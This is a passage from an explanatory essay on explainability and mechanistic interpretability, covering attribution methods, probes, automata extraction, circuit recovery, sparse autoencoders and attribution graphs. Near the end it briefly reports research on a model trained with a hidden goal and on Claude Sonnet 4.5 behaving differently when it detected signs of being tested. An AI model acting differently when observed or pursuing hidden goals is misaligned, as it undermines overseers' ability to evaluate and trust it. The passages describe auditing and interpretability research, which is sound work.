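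| Linear surrogate, all four files | 0 | 0 | Any difference between the files |
| Counterfactual explanation | Flag if absent | Flag if absent | That the network passes a file with neither default |

No row shows that the network compares the two records. The Shapley values, the surrogate and the counterfactual explanation use only inputs and outputs, so they are also the same for the alternative loan network, which detects each kind of disagreement separately.

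### Scrambling the weights

A heatmap can look convincing because it outlines the object in a photograph, even though a program can draw such an outline without using the network. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that some heatmaps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program with no training that marks sharp changes in brightness.

Their first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the heatmaps before and after. They started at the output layer and worked down, randomizing one more block at each stage until no learned weights remained. They also randomized single layers and kept the rest intact. The networks included Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller ones for pictures of digits and clothes. The researchers measured similarity in several ways, including whether the same pixels ranked highest.

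Gradient and GradCAM heatmaps changed when the researchers scrambled the network. GradCAM uses slopes at the last convolutional layer, where units respond to regions of the image. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation and from a hybrid called Guided GradCAM did not change, no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been scrambled, though the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survived partly because the method multiplies slopes by the input. Where the picture and the baseline are both black, the score is always 0, so the shape of a white digit remains visible whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that an analyst who judged the maps by eye could mistake a map from a meaningless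 network for a real explanation.

In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such networks do no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer.

The loan network shows how a method can miss such large changes. Guided backpropagation gives (1, 1) the scores 1 and 1 for any negative weight on h2. If an error changed that weight from −2 to −1, the network would wrongly flag every file with two defaults, but these scores would stay the same, while the ordinary gradient would change from −1 to 0.

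Two follow-ups qualified the results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tested eight methods on images and found that all those that leave the slopes unmodified respond to scrambled weights, which fits the earlier findings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome of the test depends on the images. It used pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to name only one of them. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network.

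These findings are compatible because guided backpropagation can find an input that a network uses without showing how the network uses it. If the loan network ignored the bureau's record, the method would correctly give that record a score of 0. Passing the scrambling test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and the gradient passes even though it leaves out the comparison between the records.

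### What a score cannot settle

A feature with a Shapley value of zero can still affect the output. Both of the loan network's records have Shapley values of 0, but changing either one leads to a flag. People often read a score of zero as proof that a feature made no difference, which would be wrong for both records. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study of the eligibility rules for clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain rules "had no effect" on how well a treatment appeared to work.

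Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this weakness affects a whole class of methods, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. The class has two defining properties:

- Completeness: the scores φ_j add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline, Σ φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)].
- Linearity: if a model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

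Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a person who uses only complete and linear scores to decide whether a model responds to changes in a feature near a particular input cannot be guaranteed to do better than guessing. Sensitivity is the chance of a correct answer when the model does respond, and specificity is the chance of a correct answer when it does not, each taken for the least favourable model. Answering "yes" with probability p, regardless of the scores, gives a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. No way of reading the scores can guarantee a higher total.

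This is because very different models can have the same scores. A network that outputs 0 for every file also has Shapley values of 0 and 0 at (1, 1). Anyone who sees only those zeros must give the same answer for both networks, though changing either record affects the output of only one of them. Scores can also differ between models that respond identically to a change in a single record, because the scores combine a model's behavior near the file with its behavior at a distant baseline. If the loan network gave −2 instead of 0 for a file with no defaults, its Shapley values at (1, 1) would rise to 1 and 1, but the effect of changing a single record there would stay the same.

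The theorem assumes that the features can take many values, that the baseline includes inputs at some distance from the one being explained, and that the model could be any member of a rich family, such as neural networks. It does not apply to linear models. It is also a worst-case result, so a method that fails on some conceivable network might still work on the networks people use. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the methods on eight standard datasets of tables and images, and found that the methods can also fail on average. The plain gradient was often more reliable for questions about small changes.

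They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. Two extra runs of the loan network show what happens when either record changes. A bank that wants to know whether a score depends on birthplace can change the birthplace on many applications and compare the scores, without calculating any attributions. This answers the bank's question about the model's behaviour but gives no information about the steps between input and output.

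### Disagreement between methods

The scores in the table for (1, 1) contradict one another, and the same happens in larger systems. Krishna and colleagues (2022), who called this the disagreement problem, found that popular methods often picked out different features as the most important for the same output, and that practitioners tended to settle such conflicts by rules of thumb. A method can also give almost the same explanation for different outputs. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the computer scientist Rudin, in which a program produced almost identical heatmaps to explain why a picture of a dog might count as a "husky" and why it might count as a "flute".

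It is tempting to test each explanation for faithfulness and keep the best one. But researchers measure faithfulness in several ways, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that three standard measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders:

- Infidelity compares the change in output that the scores predict with the change that occurs, and averages the squared error. Lower is better.
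- Sufficiency keeps only the features that an explanation names and measures how far the output falls. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness removes the named features and measures how far the output falls. Higher is better.

Their proof uses a model with four features, all present, and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each give the four features scores, and the two highest-scoring features in each explanation count as the ones it names.

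| Scores for the four features | Features named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each measure, as shown in bold. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but comes last on the other two measures. Removing either of its two features does more damage than removing any other single feature. However, the output is only 1 when just those two are present, because most of their effect depends on the other features.

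Even with a single measure, changing the test cases can reverse the ranking of two methods. At the loan file (1, 1), if the test removes one default at a time, the infidelity is 0 for the gradient and 1 for the Shapley values. If the test removes both defaults together, the infidelity is 4 for the gradient and 0 for the Shapley values.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these measures assess different things, rather than measuring a single underlying quantity badly, because "faithful" leaves open what an explanation claims. A list of two features might mean that the output depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it, and these claims need different tests. They give the example of a loan model in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit enquiries by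 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the short credit history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

Measuring each factor's effect separately does not always work. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so the method attributes none of the penalty to either factor. The loan network's Shapley values do not reveal an effect of the first kind. Any method that gives one number to each feature must treat the effects of combinations arbitrarily. Stating the combination directly would avoid this problem.

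### Probes

A probe, or diagnostic classifier, starts from a network's internal states, whereas the methods described so far start from the input. It reads some property from those states, such as whether a word is a noun. Barez and colleagues date the peak of this work to 2016–2019, when researchers catalogued many kinds of information present in networks, including parts of speech and sentence lengths.

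The arithmetic study by Hupkes and colleagues is the best case for probes because it tested two complete accounts of the steps against each other. For (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), working bracket by bracket and keeping a running total require these values along the way:

| Last symbol read | Value if it works bracket by bracket | Value if it keeps a running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
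| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Final bracket | −1 | −1 |

Both procedures give the right answer, so no test of outputs could separate them, but the probes' results fitted the running total better.

Arithmetic fixes every intermediate value in advance, so the researchers could not adjust their interpretation to suit the results. They also used the same kind of probe for both procedures, so the probe's general power cannot easily explain why one fitted better. Few other tasks allow such a test. For example, nobody can list the two or three procedures a network might use to translate a poem, along with the value each would require after every word.

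### Information that the network does not use

A probe's success can come from its own training. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict those labels from a language model's activations. Because the labels are random, a probe can do well only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, they found that some popular probes were not very selective and that linear probes were more selective than probes with a hidden layer.

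The same check works on the loan network. A linear probe can read from the two hidden units, without error, whether both records show a default. To run the check, we label each of the four files "yes" or "no" by coin flip. Two files share the hidden state (1, 0), so the probe receives only three different points, and a straight line can separate them however they are labeled. The probe scores 100% if the two files that share a state get the same label and 75% if they don't, so it averages 87.5% on meaningless labels. This high average makes the perfect score for "both" much less impressive.

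Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present. In the version of the loan network with the extra unit h3 = x1, a probe can read the declared default perfectly from the hidden layer, although h3 has no effect on the output. Information from the input often remains in a network only because nothing has removed it.

Testing whether a network uses the information a probe finds requires changing that information. Later in 2018, a group that included Hupkes did this with a language model that had to match verbs to singular or plural subjects. They used their probes to correct the model's internal states while it processed difficult sentences, and its accuracy rose considerably. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues deleted a property from a model's activations and measured how much worse its predictions became, a method they called amnesic probing. They found that how well a probe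 could read a property was a poor predictor of how much the model needed it.

Much of the later research on the inside of networks moved from reading information to intervening on it, as in the interchange interventions of causal abstraction. Probes are still useful for finding places to intervene. An intervention would strengthen the arithmetic result. If someone changed the running total after the 3 from 6 to 8, a network that used this total should give a final answer of 1 instead of −1.

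### Whether a simplified model can explain

Some critics conclude from results like these that post hoc methods do not explain models at all. In the broadest version of this argument, Afroogh and colleagues argue that if a surrogate model matches the original completely and faithfully, the original was never a black box and nobody needs the surrogate. Otherwise, they say, explaining how the two models are related requires a third model, then a fourth, and so on without end.

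The second half of this argument is weak, because a person can judge a surrogate without building another model. The formula 2 − x1 − x2, which LIME approaches when it gives nearly all the weight to the closest copies of (1, 1), matches the loan network on three of the four files. On the fourth, which has no defaults, the formula gives 2 and the network gives 0. A person who compares them on all four files therefore knows where the formula fails. Afroogh and colleagues also overstate the 2018 experiments when they write that explanation methods give the same result whatever the underlying model, since gradients and GradCAM passed.

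In a hospital study, a language model chose imaging protocols for brain scans, and integrated gradients highlighted words in the referral. Removing those words made the model much less accurate, but specialists found that the highlighted words often missed what mattered medically. Afroogh and colleagues cite this as an example of a misleading explanation. It could equally be an accurate explanation of a model that relied on the wrong words, a possibility they raise elsewhere in the paper.

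The second example is a loan model that uses age only to cancel out the effect of age on other figures. An explanation that highlights age would be right about the model, even though age is unrelated to default. It would be a mistake to treat this fact about the processing as a fact about borrowers.

Fleisher had already answered a narrower form of the charge, which he calls the rationalisation objection. It starts from the facts that a surrogate computes a different function from the original and sometimes gives different outputs. Babic and colleagues concluded in 2021 that such models provide only "ersatz understanding". Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion, because scientists learn a great deal from models that are false in the same ways.

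One of his examples is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up almost no space and did not attract one another. Another is a model of why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours, which assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These deliberate falsehoods make a model simple enough to follow, mark some factors as unimportant, and remove real influences that would obscure the pattern of interest.

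LIME can identify a feature that affects a neural network's output, even though the surrogate model it uses does not work like the network. Fleisher describes an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. LIME greyed out the animals and left the snow, which revealed that the classifier was relying on the background. Anyone could check this by showing the classifier a husky in snow.

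Fleisher defends explanations that omit three kinds of information: factors with little or no effect on the output, what would happen if the input were very different (when the user cares about small changes), and internal steps that do not bear on the user's question. The formula 2 − x1 − x2 is a good idealisation in this sense for an applicant who wants to know the effect of changing one record.

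The defence does not cover the formula that gives 0.5 for every file. The formula's slopes of 0 mark both records as unimportant when both matter, and Fleisher himself requires close agreement with the original model near the input. The defence also does not cover a heatmap that stays the same when someone scrambles the weights, because such a map carries no information about what the network has learned. It does not help an engineer who needs to know what h2 does, because the internal steps are the pattern of interest for that engineer.

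Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law holds, but people given a LIME explanation rarely learn how far from the original input it applies. Fleisher concedes that many explanations in use may not be well supported, citing the disagreement between LIME and SHAP. He claims that nothing rules out good explanations in principle, and the tests described here do not contradict this.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends a different use of these methods, in scientific research. Oh compares them with the accounts that human experts give of their own judgements. Bilalić and colleagues found that experts often attended to different things from those they said they had considered, yet others reasonably rely on experts with good track records. Oh accepts an explanation if it is true within limits that its users state openly, a condition he calls "bounded factivity". If a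 heatmap suggests that a medical model relies on a protein, researchers can test in the laboratory whether that protein is involved in the disease.

Such a test can confirm that the protein matters in the disease without confirming that the model used it, just as a wrong account of an expert's reasoning can lead to a correct discovery. Oh's defence therefore supports using the methods to generate hypotheses about the world much more than it supports using them as evidence of how a model reached an output.

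Citing Bilodeau and colleagues, Oh also excludes methods that do no better than random attribution. This could rule out SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most widely used methods, for questions about how changing one feature would affect the output, unless someone has tested them on the task at hand. He also excludes generative models, so his defence does not cover the language models behind chat assistants.

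## Reverse-engineering studies: how much of the processing has been recovered

Engineers have to work out from a network's weights and activations what procedure it learned in training for turning input into output. Researchers now call this work mechanistic interpretability, though it began before the name existed. They have recovered almost the whole procedure in some small networks, but only parts of it in language models.

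### Tables of states from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries its hidden activations over from each symbol to the next. Around 1990, several groups trained such networks to sort strings of 0s and 1s by a simple rule, such as accepting every string that does not contain three 0s in a row. A finite-state automaton can do the same job. It has a fixed number of states (the example rule needs four) and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol.

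| State | What the machine has read | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing yet, or a 1 last | B | A | Yes |
| B | One 0 since the last 1 | C | A | Yes |
| C | Two 0s since the last 1 | D | A | Yes |
| D | Three 0s in a row at some point | D | D | No |

If a network works this way, the table is a complete explanation, because it contains every state and transition. Giles, Miller and colleagues extracted such rules by grouping a network's states into clusters (*Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, 1991). Omlin and Giles then tested how good the rules were (*Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, 1996).

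Their program divides each unit's range, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals, which cuts the space of possible states into boxes. It starts from the network's initial state, feeds in a 0 and, separately, a 1, and notes which box each leads to. It repeats this from every new box until no more appear. Each box becomes a state of the automaton, and a standard procedure merges states that give the same results for every further input. In an example with two units and q = 3, the network entered only six of the nine boxes, and the program produced an automaton for the rule about three 0s.

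For the main test, Omlin and Giles generated a random automaton with ten states and trained 25 networks on 1,000 strings classified by that automaton. The networks misclassified 4.59% of new strings that were 1,000 symbols long. The smallest automata extracted from the networks that fitted all the training strings misclassified 0.02%.

The automaton therefore matches the rule more closely than it matches the network. If the network is wrong on 4.59% of the strings and the automaton on 0.02%, they must disagree on more than 4.5% of them. Omlin and Giles attribute the networks' errors to internal states that become less stable as a string gets longer. The table does not represent this instability, so it cannot explain why a network misclassified a particular string.

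The table also depends on q. Omlin and Giles extracted three different automata from one network by setting q to 3, 6 and 8. All three fitted the training strings, and they recommend using the smallest automaton.

Kolen, in *Fool's Gold*, had already argued that extracted automata can be illusions. Two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input, which may not be true of two points in the same box. Kolen started a three-unit network from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After seventeen steps, some of the points gave the output A and others B, and smaller boxes would only have delayed this split.

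Kolen's other example is a white dot on a spinning wheel. An observer who records only whether the dot is on the left or the right gets sequences that a fairly simple type of grammar can describe. An observer who divides the circle into three regions needs a more powerful type of grammar, although the wheel is the same. Kolen does not object to engineers who train a network to find an automaton and then discard the network, but anyone who keeps the network has to check that the automaton matches it.

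Later methods include such a check. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), a program looks for strings on which the network and the current automaton disagree, then corrects the automaton. For networks that correspond to small automata, the automaton and the network generally agreed more than 99% of the time after about a minute or less of computing. Some of the disagreements revealed wrong patterns that a network had learned. In one failed attempt, the program ran out of time with an automaton of 134 states that did hardly better than chance.

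In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) extracted faithful automata for every language in a standard benchmark. Extraction was easier when they had kept training a network after it stopped making mistakes, because the extra training compressed its internal states. How much an engineer can recover thus depends partly on how the developer trained the network.

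### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered the algorithm that a one-layer transformer had learned for adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after division by 113. For example, 50 + 80 gives 17. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these, but began to get nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

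The network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a number a by sin(wa) and cos(wa). Its attention and feedforward steps then combine the two inputs, using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).

From these it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c, which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

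For 50 + 80 with k = 14, the number 50 becomes an angle of about 70° and 80 becomes about 328°. The sum is 398°, or 38° past a full turn, which is the angle for 17, the right answer. But the angle for 25 is 35°, so this frequency barely separates 25 from 17. The network therefore adds up the results for five frequencies.

| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
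| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The table counts the frequencies equally, whereas the trained network gives more weight to 42 and 52.

Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, and removing all the others slightly improved its performance. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with this sum, the loss on new pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. As with the automata, the explanation does the task better than the network. The remaining 5% is still part of how the network arrived at its scores, even though it looks like noise.

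The account is least exact in the middle of the network, where the attention heads (separate attention calculations within a layer) and the hidden units only approximate the products of sines and cosines. The formulas explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the sums that the last step reads from the hidden units.

Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results with other numbers of layers and other primes. However, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts, Zhong and colleagues later showed that networks can learn a different algorithm for the same task. They called this algorithm "pizza" and the original "clock", and found that a network can also run several algorithms in parallel. An explanation of one network may therefore not fit another that does the same task, as with the two loan networks.

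### Understanding measured by the length of a proof

Someone who knows how a network works should be able to prove that it gives right answers without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) based a measurement on this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The 16.8 million possible inputs are few enough to check them all, and the models answered 99.92% of them correctly on average.

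The models have one attention head and no feedforward network. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, then copies what it attends to. For the input 10, 60, 58, 61, it gives about 76% of its attention to 61, 22% to 60, 2% to 58 and almost none to 10, so 61 gets the highest score. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and the largest number is that small in roughly one input in 8,000.

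A proof in this study is a calculation that guarantees a minimum accuracy. Its length is the number of arithmetic operations it needs. Wherever the proof leaves part of the network unexplained, it has to assume that this part does as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues also estimated the "unexplained dimensions", the number of values that someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully. They compared 102 types of proof, including these:

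| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it tries every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| The network's separate paths; it checks inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| The tendency to attend to larger numbers, so that it can treat small numbers together | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| The same, but with cruder estimates of how the parts combine | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

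The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is sixteen times shorter than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that fitted the simplified description of attention more closely.

A guarantee of 70% does not mean that the explanation is 30% wrong, because the proof has to assume the worst case. Each simplification leaves a small error, and the proof must treat these errors as if they all pushed towards the wrong answer, although in practice they mostly do not build up. In one case, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why these errors stay harmless. If they are right, people may correctly describe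 a network's main mechanism and still be unable to show that the rest can be ignored.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general test of explanations because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. Such proofs are still far from covering language models, which have dozens of layers and feedforward networks. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insight into the models they studied.

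### Features instead of units

Single units in a language model are a poor basis for an explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features (properties of the text that it uses in its computation) than it has units.

A layer with two units can represent three features by assigning them directions 120° apart in a plane. When only the first feature is present, the reading is 1 along its direction and −0.5 along the other two, and a ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. When the first two features are present, the reading along each of their directions is 0.5, half the true strength. The arrangement works well as long as few features are present at once.

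A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to unpack such a layer. It converts the layer's activations into a much longer list of feature values, then rebuilds the activations from that list. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many features, so only a few are active for any token. Researchers label a feature, for example as "legal language", by looking at the texts that activate it.

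This describes a state of the model, but an explanation also needs the transitions. A transcoder takes the input of a feedforward network and predicts its output through a list of sparse features, so it can stand in for the step itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, used a version in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to that layer and all later ones:

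a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ·x_ℓ), ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ·a_1 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ·a_ℓ.

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the feature values and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of the feedforward network. The matrices E and D contain the trained weights, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. About a hundred features are active for each token.

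They then replaced all the feedforward networks in the 18-layer model with the transcoder. The resulting replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. Even so, someone who relied only on the replacement model would often be explaining an output that the original did not give.

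### One graph from prompt to output

To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues adjust the replacement model to fit a single prompt. They freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run and add back the transcoder's error at each layer and token. These adjustments guarantee that the model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

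An attribution graph maps the steps in the adjusted model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible outputs. A connection's strength is its source's activation multiplied by a weight, so a feature with an activation of 3 contributes 1.5 to the next feature if the weight between them is 0.5. The contributions to a feature add up to its value before the threshold.

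In one published example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model continues with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features for writing its first letter in the right position. These activate features for writing "DAG", which raise the score of that token. Features that represent being inside an acronym, and inside one that starts with N, also raise that token's score.

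The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which the method holds fixed. The graph shows that information passed from "Digital" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to that word. This is a serious omission, because a large part of writing an acronym is finding the right words in the right order.

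Error nodes leave another gap because they can influence features and outputs but have no incoming connections, so nobody can trace their influence back to the prompt. Researchers also remove the weaker parts of a graph to make it readable, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections can remain, and the simple diagram with three paths appears only after people group similar features by hand.

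Because the adjusted model might work differently from the original, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original and checked whether other features and the output responded as the graph predicted. The responses mostly went in the predicted direction. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

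Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says, fairly, that attribution graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method. In discussing the results, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the work to biology because it studies complex systems whose mechanisms nobody designed.

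### Whether the labels are right

A graph is only as informative as the labels on its features. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a chest X-ray model with a unit labelled "lung opacity" that actually responds to markings added by a particular hospital. A doctor who trusted the label would think the model had found a symptom.

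Yan and colleagues derived a guarantee for the common procedure of comparing a unit with a list of m candidate concepts on n test images and choosing the best match. If the measure is accuracy, the share of images on which unit and concept agree, then with probability at least 1 − δ

accuracy of the chosen label ≥ accuracy of the best label − 2·√(ln(2m/δ) / 2n).

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the chosen label is at most about 4.6 percentage points worse than the best one on the list.

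The best label on the list can still describe a unit poorly. In one of their simulations, a unit is active on 5% of images and the concept appears in 0.1%. The unit is active on 90% of the images that show the concept, and its activity matches the concept's presence or absence on 95% of all images. Yet only 1.8% of the images that activate the unit show the concept, so the label describes very little of what the unit usually responds to. Precision, which is measured only on the images that activate the unit, would reveal this. But only 500 of the 10,000 images here activate the unit, which widens the guaranteed margin to about 21 points.

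The guarantee also depends on the test images being a random sample of the ones that matter. If all the images with lung opacity came from the hospital with the markings, testing more images of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. Yan and colleagues repeat the procedure on resampled sets of images to show how much a label depends on the sample, and they report several possible concepts when the label varies.

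Even a correct label describes only when a unit is active. Like a successful probe, it does not show that the network uses the information.

### Five ways to grade an explanation

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers assess every claim about a network's internal workings on five dimensions and report unfavourable results along with good ones.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
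|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of changing the parts? | Correlation between scores and effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | Share of performance that the reconstructed activations recover |
| Stability | Do the findings survive a new random seed or a rewording of the input? | Overlap between the features from separate runs |
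| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | Performance without the parts, or with only those parts |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions for new inputs |

High scores on these measures can be misleading. Suppose that removing a layer's output raises a model's loss from 2 to 10, and that replacing the output with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction brings the loss back down to 2.4. The reconstruction reverses 7.6 of the 8-point increase, or 95%, but a model with a loss of 2.4 may be much weaker than one with a loss of 2.

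The result of a causal validity test depends on how parts are "removed". Suppose someone claims that the loan network's first hidden unit is the whole circuit, and tests this by fixing the second unit, h2, at a constant value. With h2 at 0, the network is right on three of the four files. With h2 at 1, its value for a file with two defaults, the network is right on one. With h2 at its average of 0.25, the network never gives exactly the right output. The proposed circuit's score therefore depends on the value chosen for h2, which isn't part of that circuit.

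Miller and colleagues found the same problem in language models in 2024. The scores of circuits changed considerably with details of how researchers replaced the parts of the model outside the circuit. One of the circuits they examined was from Wang and colleagues' 2023 study of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that together reproduced 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

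They also ran a stricter test of completeness. If a circuit contains everything that matters, removing some of its heads should have the same effect on the circuit alone as on the full model. This held for most sets of heads they tried, but a targeted search found sets whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently. Some heads outside the main path take over when others are missing, so a description of the normal run may not predict what happens when heads are removed.

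Stability is a particular problem for sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose trained them on the same data from a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that 30% of the features were shared. The other features may still describe the model accurately, since there can be more than one accurate description of the same model. But anyone who claims that a model "has" a certain feature should check that it appears in more than one run.

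Barez and colleagues concede that the thresholds for a good score are somewhat arbitrary and that testing all five dimensions takes a lot of resources. An explanation can also do well with specialists in the method but badly with experts in the model's subject.

### Models trained to have small circuits

The sparse models of Gao and colleagues, in which training removes nearly all the connections, do well on causal validity. One model, trained on Python code, had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Early units convert the opening mark into two signals, one showing that a quotation mark is present and the other showing whether it is single or double. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the quoted text.

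This circuit performs the task with the rest of the model removed, and the model fails without it. Much like the automata, it provides a short list of steps that a person can follow from input to output, though only for one simple behaviour. Gao and colleagues could only partly explain the circuits for harder tasks, such as keeping track of a variable's type. An explanation of a sparse model also does not apply to the larger, ordinary models that people use unless somebody shows that those work in the same way.

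### Complete understanding or useful findings

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a full account of a model. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe "ambitious" interpretability as the search for a complete and predictive theory of a model's internal algorithms. Its supporters, including Gao, argue that a partial account cannot rule out a hidden failure, because the failure may lie in the unexplained part. They propose starting with lenient measures of how well features and circuits explain behaviour and making those measures stricter as the methods improve.

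"Pragmatic" interpretability instead looks for findings that help with a specific problem, even if much of the model remains unexplained. Its advocates, including Nanda, who led the modular-addition study, choose tasks on which they can measure success with today's models, and are willing to use methods that ignore the model's internals if those work better. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams' attempts to discover it showed which methods worked.

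In a second example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when its input contained signs of a test. Researchers found a direction in its activations linked to awareness of being tested, and suppressed it to observe how the model behaved without that awareness. They did not need to know how the model recognised a test to do this.

Attribution graphs can be useful even to people who never read them. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* made a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and trained a classifier on the graphs' structure. The structure was highly predictive of whether a step was wrong.

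The pragmatic findings can show that a certain factor changed a particular output, but not that nothing else did, so they only partly explain how the output arose. Showing that one factor mattered may be enough for an examiner to object to a loan score. But an examiner who had to certify that an applicant's birthplace had no effect on the score would need something closer to the ambitious account, or at least a search thorough enough to have found any such effect. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of this for large models, and detailed analysis of the largest ones is sometimes too expensive to attempt.

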